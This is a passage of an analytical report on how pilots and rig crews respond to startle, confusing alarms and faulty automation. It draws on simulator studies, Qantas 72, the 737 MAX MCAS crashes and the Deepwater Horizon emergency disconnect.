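- One of the pilots Martin interviewed described an airline captain who froze while descending steeply towards an apartment building. The first officer warned him repeatedly, tried to take the controls and even hit him, without success. The captain recovered when the building came into view, and they narrowly missed it.
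- Another described a student military pilot who froze while recovering from a spin and would not let go of the controls. The instructor hit him until he released them, and recovered the aircraft close to the height at which they would have had to bail out.

The captain at Toronto had made a decision and begun to carry it out before freezing, so freezing can interrupt an intervention as well as prevent one from starting. The other two cases show that a second person does not remove the danger if the one who froze still holds the controls. Martin and his co-authors favour the explanation that dread overwhelms the mind, but the observers saw only behaviour, and nobody measured what these pilots were feeling.

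### Measuring startle and surprise separately

Martin's experiment did not separate the startling noise from the surprise of hearing it at that moment. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. They tested 26 professional pilots, with 280 to 25,500 hours of flight experience, in a moving simulator set up as a light twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot flew eight scenarios alone, six with an unexpected event.

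While flying, the pilots also did a listening task. They heard a digit every 2.5 seconds and pressed a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. They were told to put flying first, so slower answers would indicate that the pilot had less attention to spare. Chen and colleagues recorded answers to ten digits after each event, over 28 seconds, and compared them with each pilot's answers on the runway.

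After every scenario, the pilots rated statements such as "It made me physically flinch" for startle and "I did not see it coming" for surprise. The scores ran from 1 to 5. The averages were as follows:

| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Added reaction time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 2.76 | 4.01 | 0.46 s | −30.0 |
| Flap stuck on one side | 2.63 | 4.22 | 0.33 s | −12.7 |
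| Cargo sliding to the tail | 2.58 | 4.09 | 0.33 s | −13.1 |
| False stall alarm | 2.85 | 4.32 | 0.29 s | −9.6 |
| Main flight display going black | 2.07 | 3.94 | 0.17 s | −2.3 |
| Lightning strike | 3.28 | 3.44 | 0.12 s | −5.4 |
| Normal take-off | 1.17 | 1.91 | 0.13 s | −1.9 |
| Normal landing | 1.29 | 1.82 | 0.09 s | −1.9 |

Some scenarios needed more flying than others, so Chen and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios and between pilots. Each extra point of rated startle was associated with a 49-millisecond longer reaction time, which was statistically significant. Each extra point of rated surprise was associated with an increase of only 2 milliseconds, which was not significant. Neither rating predicted accuracy.

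The difference in reaction time between a 1 and a 5 on the startle scale is only about a fifth of a second. The demands of flying the aircraft had a larger effect. Pilots were slowest when they had to correct the flight path by hand after the engine failed, the flap stuck or the cargo moved. Lightning startled them most, but it required no action, and their reaction times soon recovered. The reaction times also measure how quickly pilots answered about a digit, not how quickly they responded to the emergency, so a slower answer may simply mean that the pilot was concentrating on the aircraft, as instructed.

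More experienced pilots' reactions slowed less, with a correlation of about −0.60 between flight hours and added reaction time. Age had almost the same correlation with added reaction time and was closely correlated with flight hours, so their effects cannot be separated in these data. In her 2025 dissertation, Chen found no effect of flight hours on how 89 airline pilots rated their reactions to startling and surprising scenarios, though more anxious pilots reported more stress. Experience may help pilots cope with a startle without making them feel it less.

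Surprise may still be harmful despite the weak result. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too easy to explain. An engine failure is unexpected, but a trained pilot can soon recognise it. The listening task also measured how fast the pilots answered, so it could not show whether they correctly understood what the aircraft was doing. An officer on the Royal Majesty, for example, could have done the task perfectly while believing the false position on the screen.

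### Why the studies disagree

Some experiments have found little or no harm from startle. Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025), in *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, gave people a single controlled mental task. As Chen and colleagues summarise the results, startle did not impair performance, and people even did slightly better after it when the mental load was high. However, a simulated-flight study by Duchevet and colleagues (2025) matched Chen's findings, with an effect of startle but no distinct effect of surprise.

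Chen and colleagues attribute the conflict with Schwartz's results mainly to the setting. People in a laboratory know that the noise is harmless and can put all their effort into one task, so they may quickly make up for the disruption. A pilot has less attention to spare and may feel more threatened. *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses* supports part of this explanation, noting that startle in harmless conditions relies on the same mechanisms but has smaller effects. Adrenaline could explain the slight improvement, since it prepares the body to act and a mild dose might help someone whose task is clear.

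The choice of measure may explain the difference in results as much as the setting does. An average can hide a few people who react very badly. In Martin's experiment, eleven of the 18 pilots lost about two seconds at most, while five went dangerously low. His results and the small effects found elsewhere are compatible if startle affects most people slightly and a few badly. Timing could also widen the gap between his results and the others, since a three-second lapse does little harm in level flight but a great deal just above the decision altitude. Testing this would require startling many more pilots, several times each, to see whether the same people react badly each time.

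### Air France 447 and the limits of staged emergencies

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. Pilots learn to lower the nose in a stall, but the first officer pulled it up and kept pulling as the aircraft stalled. Because the aircraft had still been flyable, the crash drew attention to how crews react to sudden failures. European and US regulators have since included startle and surprise in the rules for training pilots to prevent and recover from a loss of control.

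The rules came before much of the evidence, and *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) cites them as a reason to gather more. Startle's role in the accident is also inferred. Martin and his co-authors consider the first pull on the controls typical of a startle, but the stall lasted three to four minutes, far longer than the 30 seconds of impairment they cite. They suggest that repeated startles or continuing impairment could account for the difference. Misunderstanding what the aircraft was doing would explain the long pull at least as well, and would call for a different kind of training.

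Simulator experiments can show that a sudden noise makes some qualified pilots react late, but not how many would freeze in a real emergency. In Martin's experiment, 39% of the 18 pilots performed very poorly, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 61%. Freezing may also be too rare for such small samples to detect reliably. If one pilot in 20 froze in a given emergency, a group of 18 would include no such pilot about 40% of the time. Even the five pilots in Martin's experiment who went too low kept flying well enough to land or climb away.

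Simulators probably understate fear, since participants know they will not be hurt. Chen and colleagues expect real emergencies to startle pilots more strongly than their simulated ones did. Real emergencies can also produce alarms for minutes, as they did for the crews of Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. But a bang timed to go off seconds before a critical decision may exaggerate how often startle matters in ordinary flying.

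Accidents and survivors' accounts provide better evidence on freezing because the fear was real, but nobody controlled or measured the conditions. Martin and his co-authors cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of people behave this way when their lives are in danger. The estimate covers people in disasters generally, many of them untrained passengers with no controls in front of them, so it does not give a rate for pilots. Interviews with pilots cannot provide that rate either, because most of those who froze and did not recover in time died.

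## Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The bang in Martin's simulator ended at once, but a faulty sensor can keep sending false readings and setting off alarms for the rest of a flight. A fault of this kind made an Airbus A330 dive twice on Qantas Flight 72 in October 2008. Ten years later, false readings pushed down the noses of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft on three flights within five months. Two of those flights crashed, killing 346 people.

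All four flights had false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose reduces the angle, so both manufacturers installed programs that could do this automatically. When the reading is falsely high, such a program pushes down the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and the pilots have to stop it.

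### The two dives of Qantas 72

Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. Pilots steer an A330 with a sidestick, which sends signals to the flight-control computers. The computers move the control surfaces and can override the pilot to prevent a stall. Three data units supply them with the aircraft's speed, altitude, angle of attack and other measurements.

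The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in *In-flight upset* (2011) how the computers came to accept a false reading. They compared three measurements of the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed greatly from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This worked well against a single false spike, but not against several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB knew of no other dive from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours.

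At 12:40:26 local time, with the aircraft at 37,000 feet, one data unit began sending false spikes. It labelled the false angles of attack as valid, and the crew saw no fault message about them. The autopilot disconnected, and alarms indicated that the aircraft was both stalling and flying too fast. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, Captain Kevin Sullivan switched to the second autopilot, but the warnings continued and made him uneasy. He disconnected the autopilot, flew by hand and called the first officer back to the cockpit.

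Two minutes after the first spike, the computers commanded a sharp dive. Sullivan pulled the sidestick all the way back, but the aircraft did not respond for almost two seconds. He released the sidestick and made small nose-up movements until the aircraft responded. The nose had dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The command to dive lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

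The crew climbed back to 37,000 feet and began dealing with the failure messages. As they tried to reset a flight-control computer, the nose dropped again, 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first dive. The second dive was milder, at 3.5 degrees and about 400 feet, but Sullivan's inputs had no effect for longer.

The pilots still did not know which systems were working. Sullivan suspected the flight-control computer and decided not to engage it again. He was partly right, because the flight-control computers had commanded the dives, but the false data came from a faulty data unit and would continue until someone shut that unit down. His decision may therefore not explain why there was no third dive. It was still reasonable, since the crew's attempt to reset the computer had coincided with the second dive and they could not tell whether it had caused it.

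The crew could not have fully diagnosed the data unit's fault during the flight. The ATSB investigated for three years and never established what had triggered it. The crew decided that further dives were possible, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive. The ATSB judged their responses "timely and appropriate".

### The captain's account

More than a decade later, Sullivan told Flight Safety Australia that he had experienced startle, confusion, overload and a surge of adrenalin, and that he had to manage this reaction in himself and his co-pilot after each dive. The reaction he describes resembles the "fight or flight" response, although he does not call it fear. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder and stopped flying in 2016.

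Sullivan, a former US Navy fighter pilot, had more than 13,500 flying hours. He credits his navy training in loss of control for his instinct to release the sidestick, and doubts that most pilots would have done the same. He says that nothing in his airline training helped him that day.

This account relies on one pilot's memory. He has since written a book about the flight and pressed for more realistic training, which may affect what he emphasises. A flight recorder can show how he moved the stick but not why. If his description is accurate, a pilot can be badly shaken and still act well. His first attempt to stop the dive failed because the computers did not respond to the stick, not because of his state of mind.

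### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The NTSB describes how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

A 737 pilot raises or lowers the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators on the tail. A larger surface, the horizontal stabiliser, sets the aircraft's general tendency to climb or descend. Pilots adjust it, which is called trimming, so that they don't have to push or pull on the column constantly. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted, and the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was above a threshold.

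Pilots could counter MCAS in two ways. They could trim the nose up again with switches on the control wheel, which stopped MCAS, but it moved the stabiliser again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming. They could also use two cutout switches to disconnect all electric trim. This stopped MCAS for as long as the switches stayed in the cutout position, but it also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

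The cutout switches were part of an existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", meaning one that moves when it should not. Pilots had to memorise the first steps. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the flight manual or in pilot training, so before the first crash the crews did not know that it existed, although they knew a way to stop it.

### Three flights with the same fault

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
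|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 October 2018 | 29 October 2018 | 10 March 2019 |
| Left sensor compared with right | About 21° higher | About 21° higher | About 59° higher |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Three | Two | Two |
| Use of cutout switches | The captain cut out the trim about eight minutes after take-off, restored it a few minutes later, then cut it out again | None | The crew cut out the trim after the second MCAS activation, then apparently restored it about half a minute before impact |
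| What happened next | The crew trimmed by hand and landed in Jakarta | MCAS kept activating until the crash | MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived |

The final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, describes the two Lion Air flights, which used the same aircraft. Just before Flight 043, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but their test did not reveal that the new one read about 21° too high. An engineer told the captain about the repair, and the captain was convinced that it had solved the aircraft's earlier problems.

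As Flight 043 left the ground, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the entire flight of about 96 minutes. The captain compared his instruments with the others, concluded that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. He then looked down to get the checklist. A third pilot, who was also qualified on the 737 MAX and was travelling in the spare cockpit seat, told him the aircraft was diving.

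The first officer said that the control column was heavy and, after three automatic nose-down movements, that it was too heavy to hold. The captain recognised a runaway stabiliser and used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he restored it a few minutes later, the nose-down movements returned almost immediately, confirming that the switches had stopped them, and he cut it out again. The KNKT does not give his reason for restoring the trim.

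The third pilot helped notice the problem while one pilot was looking for a checklist and the other was struggling with the controls. The KNKT attributes the diagnosis to the captain. It also records that he felt a "sense of panic and mental pressure" during the flight, so his panic did not prevent him from finding an effective response. Nobody can know whether he would have found it in time without the third pilot's warning.

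He continued to Jakarta because none of the three checklists he had completed included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. This was unusual. Of 30 flights on which Boeing recorded an active stick shaker between 2001 and 2018, 24 returned or diverted and five continued.

The next crew learned little from his success. He reported several instrument problems to the engineer in Jakarta, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. He believed the stick shaker was only a result of the other faults. He did tell the airline electronically that an automatic trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The safety department acknowledged this report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after Flight 610 crashed.

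The stick shaker also started as Flight 610 took off. The first officer asked whether the captain intended to return to the airport, and the captain did not reply. About two minutes after lift-off, with the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain then had the flaps extended, which kept MCAS off for more than two minutes. There is no evidence that either pilot understood why the trouble had eased. The flaps then retracted again, and the voice recorder captured no discussion of this.

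Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times. The crew, mostly the captain, trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, told the captain there wasn't one, then found it and began to read it aloud. The captain sent for an airline engineer who was travelling as a passenger, but the crew did not use the cutout switches.

Ten minutes into the flight, the captain asked the first officer to take control. The KNKT's timeline includes no briefing about the trim. In the final minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for more than 20 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about ten. He had to pull on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. When he exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was speaking to a controller, said it was OK. All 189 people on board died.

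Neither pilot froze. The captain had intervened more than 20 times, and the first officer was pulling hard on the column and trimming when the recording ended. But they did not work out what was happening, and the handover ended a workable response that the captain may have been making almost by reflex. The captain's reassurance in the last seconds could have been denial, inattention or trust in the first officer, and the recording does not show which.

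By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a flight manual revision instructing pilots to use the cutout switches if a false angle-of-attack reading caused repeated nose-down trim, and to leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. After take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° and the stick shaker started. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, which the captain only partly reversed. He fully countered the second activation, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

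This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. According to the KNKT's summary of Ethiopia's preliminary findings, the crew found that trimming by hand did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which would have been impossible with the switches still in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

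The crew probably restored the electric trim because they could not move the stabiliser any other way. If so, they relied on equipment they had good reason to distrust. Such a choice fits Lee and Moray's rule, because a pilot who has little trust in the equipment may still have very little self-confidence left after finding that the manual method does not work.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

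Before a new aircraft enters service, its manufacturer has to classify possible failures by severity. The more severe the class, the stricter the safety requirements. Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation as "major", which meant that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. "Hazardous" and "catastrophic" were the two more severe classes. This classification depended on how pilots would respond, and the NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

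- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- The response would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, for example by trimming.
- Pilots would follow the emergency steps that they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its aircraft, and they were consistent with guidance from the FAA, which told manufacturers to assume that pilots would relieve heavy control forces at once.

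Boeing tested how pilots responded, beginning in a flight simulator in 2012. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots could recover with the control column alone, although the cutout switches were also available. In 2016 Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement at low speeds from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, repeated some of the assessments and kept the "major" classification.

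Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests concerned how pilots responded to unwanted MCAS operation, whatever the cause. Its engineers therefore simulated the stabiliser movement directly, without a false angle-of-attack reading from a faulty sensor. The stick shaker did not start, and no messages appeared about conflicting speeds or altitudes.

A single test can stand for every possible cause of the same movement, but only if the cause makes no difference to what the pilots see and hear. The test pilots had only a stabiliser problem, whereas the false angle-of-attack reading gave the airline pilots what looked like a stall, an instrument failure and a control problem at the same time.

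The captain of Lion Air 610 relieved the control forces by trimming, as Boeing expected, and this kept the aircraft flying for several minutes. But he didn't carry out the memorised steps that would have stopped MCAS. The assumption about strength also failed once the aircraft was far enough out of trim. Certification rules allow a two-handed pull of up to 75 pounds for a short time and 10 pounds for a long time. The first officer exceeded the short-term limit twice in the last half-minute.

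The NTSB concluded that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights and never as Boeing had assumed, even on the flight that landed safely. It relied on preliminary accident reports, but the KNKT's more detailed final report supports this conclusion for the two Lion Air flights. Three flights are enough to show that a manufacturer cannot treat a correct and immediate response as certain, but too few to estimate how often pilots would respond as Boeing expected.

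Airbus's engineers had reviewed the A330's flight-control system, assessed its safety and run tests and simulations, but none of this work revealed what would happen if spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Boeing, by contrast, had considered unwanted nose-down movement and tested how pilots responded to it, but under conditions that made the problem too easy to recognise.

### How the alarms affected the crews

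Lion Air 610's alarms began before the aircraft left the ground. Besides the stick shaker, the crew received warnings about the take-off settings, the automatic brakes, disagreeing speed and altitude readings, the bank angle, low airspeed and the pressure in the system that gives the control column its feel. Most of these had nothing to do with the stabiliser, and none identified MCAS as the cause.

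Several alarms supported a wrong explanation. Both Lion Air captains first called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was a reasonable response to the instruments but did not stop MCAS. The stick shaker also signaled the pilots to lower the nose when they needed to raise it. The 737 MAX could display a message that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, which would have pointed to the faulty part, but this message was not available on the Lion Air aircraft.

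MCAS was also hard to recognise as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing expected pilots to identify a continuous unwanted movement, but MCAS stopped whenever they trimmed and started again later. The captain of Flight 043 attributed the movements to the speed trim system, a familiar program that also adjusts the stabiliser automatically. He still used the right switches, which suggests that a pilot can stop a fault without knowing its cause, provided that the symptoms point to the right control.

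The NTSB cites research in which several simultaneous alarms overloaded and narrowed people's attention, leading them to respond late or in the wrong order. It compares the 737 MAX crashes with Air France 447, where French investigators found that a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked airspeed sensors. It recommended that manufacturers consider all the alarms a fault can cause when they make assumptions about pilots, and that the FAA require systems that show crews which action is most urgent.

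While Lion Air 610's crew dealt with the alarms, controllers gave them eight new headings in less than eight minutes. The KNKT lists these conversations among the distractions that made it harder to control the aircraft. Flight 043's captain had declared an urgent situation about five minutes after take-off and asked to keep flying straight ahead, and the controller agreed. Flight 610's crew reported a flight control problem, but the timeline records no declaration of urgency, and controllers kept directing them around other traffic.

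It is harder to say how much of the crews' difficulty came from fear. Startle may have impaired their thinking when the stick shaker began, but Flight 610 lasted another 11 minutes, too long for a single startle to explain the crew's difficulty. Continuing alarms could have kept the pilots under stress or simply given them too much to do. Either would narrow attention, and nobody measured the pilots' stress, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Fewer misleading alarms would help in either case, whereas training pilots to stay calm would address only the stress.

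### Automation that is wrong, strong and silent

Dekker and Woods, in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), treat the 737 MAX crashes as examples of a general danger. They begin with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about "literal-minded" machines, which act correctly according to their internal model of the world but cannot tell when that model doesn't match reality. MCAS's response would have been correct if the aircraft's nose had been too high, but the aircraft was flying normally.

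This mismatch makes the automation wrong. Automation is strong if its designers have given it extensive authority over the controls, and silent if it does not show its operators what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. It can be silent in this sense even in a very noisy cockpit, as it was on the Lion Air flights. Dekker and Woods add that such systems are often hard to direct, so an operator who realises something is wrong may still struggle to change what the machine is doing.

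Silence makes it hard to notice a fault and work out its cause, while strength and poor means of control make it hard to carry out a response. MCAS was extremely silent before the first crash, because pilots did not know it existed. The idea of calibrated trust in MCAS hardly applies to those pilots, who could only trust or distrust the aircraft as a whole, or the parts of it they knew about.

The A330 fits the description too. Its computers acted on false data and overrode the captain's sidestick without indicating why. But they commanded each dive only briefly, and the aircraft had 37,000 feet to recover. MCAS, by contrast, activated repeatedly and near the ground. Operators therefore have more time to respond to a strong system if it stops by itself, even if they cannot override it while it is acting.

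The captain of Lion Air 610 countered MCAS with his electric trim switches for more than five minutes, often by trimming for longer than MCAS had. Dekker and Woods therefore overstate one detail when they write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with those switches. Their point about MCAS's persistence is stronger, because it would start again whatever he did and he had to succeed every time.

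More broadly, Dekker and Woods argue that the MCAS program, its sensors, its alarms and the pilots' controls all belong to one system, so a faulty sensor counts as a failure of the automation. They therefore reject the view of some engineers that only the sensor was faulty and that MCAS, which did what its designers intended, had not failed. Skraaning and Jamieson, who classify the ways automation fails, agree that defining failure more narrowly is misleading. A pilot whose aircraft is diving has to stop the dive whichever component is at fault.

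Skraaning and Jamieson also point out that experiments rarely reproduce such complicated failures. They cite a review of automated driving studies in which most simulated failures involved a system changing mode unexpectedly or asking the driver to take over. Only two studies used what Skraaning and Jamieson call a systemic failure, such as the fault that triggered MCAS. Results from simpler faults, including those in the pasteurisation plant, may therefore make diagnosis seem easier than it is.

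### Whether a known procedure would have worked

The opposing view is that the pilots already had what they needed. The runaway-stabiliser steps were in their training, earlier 737s had used almost the same procedure, and the steps worked on Lion Air 043. Dekker and Woods acknowledge this argument but reply that it depends on hindsight, because an analyst who knows the cause and has unlimited time can usually find some action that would have saved the aircraft.

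The argument was strongest for the Ethiopian flight, because its crew had been sent new information after the first crash. In March 2022 comments on Ethiopia's draft report, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB stated that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures that existed at the time. The comments predate Dekker and Woods's paper, so they are not a direct reply to it, but they clearly contradict it.

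Ethiopia's investigators disagreed. They published their final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in December 2022. It blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The Ethiopian report left out the American comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. French investigators also criticized the Ethiopian report in January 2023.

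AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022) reports that the NTSB faulted Ethiopia for not sufficiently examining the crew's performance. The NTSB also disputed the claim that pilots lacked documentation about MCAS, noting that Boeing had sent the information to all airlines flying the 737 MAX four months before the crash. Aviation Week adds that regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

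The American claim about the procedure and the Ethiopian word "unrecoverable" may be compatible, because they may refer to different moments. Dekker and Woods argue that by the time the Ethiopian crew needed the hand wheel, the aircraft was moving too fast for them to turn it, and their only remaining option was to restore the electric trim. The dive could have been impossible to stop at that point even if the crew could have avoided it earlier, for instance by trimming the nose fully up before using the cutout switches.

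The crew of Lion Air 043 made the procedure work, but they had a third pilot and a smaller sensor error, and they used the switches while they could still trim by hand. The Ethiopian crew also chose the right switches, so it is hard to argue that they simply forgot the procedure. They had trouble trimming fully beforehand and turning the wheel by hand afterward against strong aerodynamic forces. Their intervention depended on timing and physical strength as well as on the decision to cut out the trim.

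In 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alarms might affect pilots' responses. In 2022, it argued that good crew management would have saved the Ethiopian aircraft. Both can be true, because a procedure that can stop a fault may still be a poor safeguard for a manufacturer to rely on if trained pilots often fail to complete it in time under the conditions the fault creates.

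## Hesitation over the emergency disconnect on Deepwater Horizon

A pilot can restore the electric trim moments after cutting it out, but other emergency controls are hard to reverse and expensive to use, even when they work as designed. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had such a control, the emergency disconnect, when an oil well failed beneath them in 2010. The case is narrower than the aircraft accidents because no autonomous controller had malfunctioned. It concerns how people decide whether to activate an automated emergency system.

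Transocean owned the rig and was drilling the Macondo well for BP, about 40 miles off Louisiana. At about 21:50 on 20 April, oil and gas shot up the well and exploded. Eleven people died and 115 escaped. The rig burned for a day and a half before it sank, and the well leaked for 87 days.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives the fullest account of events on the bridge. It covers the explosions, the fire and the evacuation, while another agency examined the drilling. The maritime news site gCaptain objected that the Coast Guard had published months before the other agency. gCaptain expected the press to blame the captain and his officers, who in its view had almost no part in causing the disaster.

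### What the disconnect did and what it cost

Computer-controlled thrusters, rather than anchors, held the rig above the well. A pipe about a mile long, called the riser, connected the rig to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed. Pressing a button started the emergency disconnect system (EDS), a programmed sequence meant to close the well and release the rig so it could move away.

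The most important blades were those of the blind shear ram, which cuts the drill pipe and seals the well. The National Academies' *Blowout Preventer System* (2012) lists several ways to activate it. The crew could activate it directly or through the EDS, from either of two control panels on the rig. Circuits on the preventer could also activate it if they lost both communications and hydraulic connection with the rig. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014) contrasts this automatic backup, known as the deadman, with the EDS, which a person had to start.

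An unnecessary disconnect would have meant cutting the drill pipe, abandoning the work in progress and later reconnecting to the well. The Coast Guard refers to "significant costs" from any unscheduled shutdown or delay. Disconnecting also carried a safety risk, because a disconnected rig drifts if its thrusters are not working.

Industry guidance gave crews little help in deciding whether to disconnect. Fleece (2015) notes in *Case Study of Emergency Disconnect Sequence in the Gulf of Mexico* that the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for blowout preventers had no provision for an emergency disconnect. The institute's later standard includes one.

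### Who could order it

The offshore installation manager commanded the rig while it was attached to a well. The captain commanded it while it travelled between wells, and was supposed to take over in any emergency. They could make this handover verbally, with an announcement to the crew whenever possible.

The rig's operations manual was inconsistent about who had authority. One passage gave the captain overriding authority over safety, but the chapter on escaping oil and gas put the installation manager in overall command during the first phase of such an emergency. In the second phase, the installation manager was to sound the general alarm and, after consulting BP's drilling representative, ask the captain to move the rig. An officer who remembered that chapter would have had some reason to wait for the installation manager. A 2009 audit had found that the rig's documents did not clearly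 establish the captain's overriding authority.

The division of command between a captain and an installation manager began with a registration mistake. The Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig, classed it as self-propelled instead of dynamically positioned, and later called this a "clerical error". US rules would not have allowed divided command on a rig of this type registered in the United States. When the chairman of the investigation suggested that divided command was standard industry practice, gCaptain replied that it was not.

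The Coast Guard concluded that the captain apparently did not know he had the authority to activate the EDS. Transocean's safety policy did require every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident. This general duty helps when a worker sees a frayed cable, but it leaves unclear whether a supervisor may disconnect the rig after its captain has told him not to.

### Alarms silenced because of false alarms

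When a detector found gas, an alarm was supposed to sound at three control stations. The officer on watch had to manually trigger the general alarm, which warned everyone aboard, after two or more detectors had activated.

The crew had weakened this system further. The chief electronics technician testified that they routinely set a number of detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at night. An inhibited detector still reported gas to the control panel, but no alarm sounded.

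The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown on the drillers' control panel for the blowout preventer. The panel stood in a cabinet with raised air pressure, which kept gas away from its electrical parts, and the system cut the panel's power if the pressure dropped. The crew bypassed this function because it caused unnecessary shutdowns. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The Coast Guard found that the crew had bypassed the shutdown for convenience, although keeping the panel on could help during a blowout, when drillers need it most.

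These are cases of what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse, and they show how needless stops can affect an emergency long before it begins. Each false alarm ruined somebody's sleep, while the benefit of a working alarm might not appear for years. Silencing a detector could therefore seem sensible every time, but the combined effect was harder to see. BP's auditors reported in September 2009 that no single person could account for which alarms the crew had overridden, or why.

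A manual alarm also gives the operator another decision to make during an emergency. On the night of the blowout, the officer on watch saw several gas alarms but did not sound the general alarm until after the explosions. "It was a lot to take in," she testified. The Coast Guard thought the alarms had probably overwhelmed the bridge crew, much as several simultaneous warnings may have overloaded the pilots of Lion Air 610.

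The inhibited detectors probably did not delay the disconnect, since many alarms reached the bridge. They mattered more for people elsewhere on the rig. The senior officer on watch telephoned the room where equipment filters the drilling mud, but nobody answered. He did not call the mud pump room, where four of the dead were last seen, because he did not know anyone was working there.

### From the first signs to the button

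Shortly before 20:00, the drilling crew and BP's well site leader agreed that a pressure test had been successful and that the cement was therefore keeping oil and gas out of the well. An earlier test had given uncertain results. The crew then began to replace the heavy drilling mud in the riser with seawater.

From about 21:00 the pressure in the drill pipe was abnormal. The people monitoring it did not recognise at first that fluids were entering the well, but by 21:50 they had started trying to close it. The reason for the delay is hard to establish because the driller, two assistant drillers and the toolpusher in charge of the shift all died.

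The drill floor had less supervision than usual because four BP and Transocean managers were visiting, and the senior toolpusher, who normally oversaw the shift, was accompanying them. At about 17:00 he told the toolpusher on duty that he would come back, but the toolpusher replied, "No, I've got this." The senior toolpusher did not return before the explosion. He testified that without the visitors he would have stayed on the drill floor and died.

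At about 21:50 an assistant driller telephoned him to report that the well had blown out, that mud was reaching the top of the derrick, and that the toolpusher on duty was closing the well.

The captain was on the bridge, where the visitors were trying out a simulator. One of the two officers who controlled the rig's position felt a jolt, and gas alarms appeared on her panel. Her senior colleague turned a camera towards the drill floor and saw mud pouring out, but could not tell where it was coming from. The drill floor called to report a "well control situation". Then the first explosion occurred and more gas alarms appeared. The engine control room called to ask what was happening, but the officer did not mention the gas. A second, more violent explosion followed and the power failed. Witnesses disagree about the order of the explosions and the power failure, and those near the engines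 thought the first blast had come from the engines.

The officers checked the thrusters, which the rig would need after a disconnect, and found none available. At 21:56 the junior officer sent a distress signal. The chief engineer said he heard the captain screaming at her for doing so.

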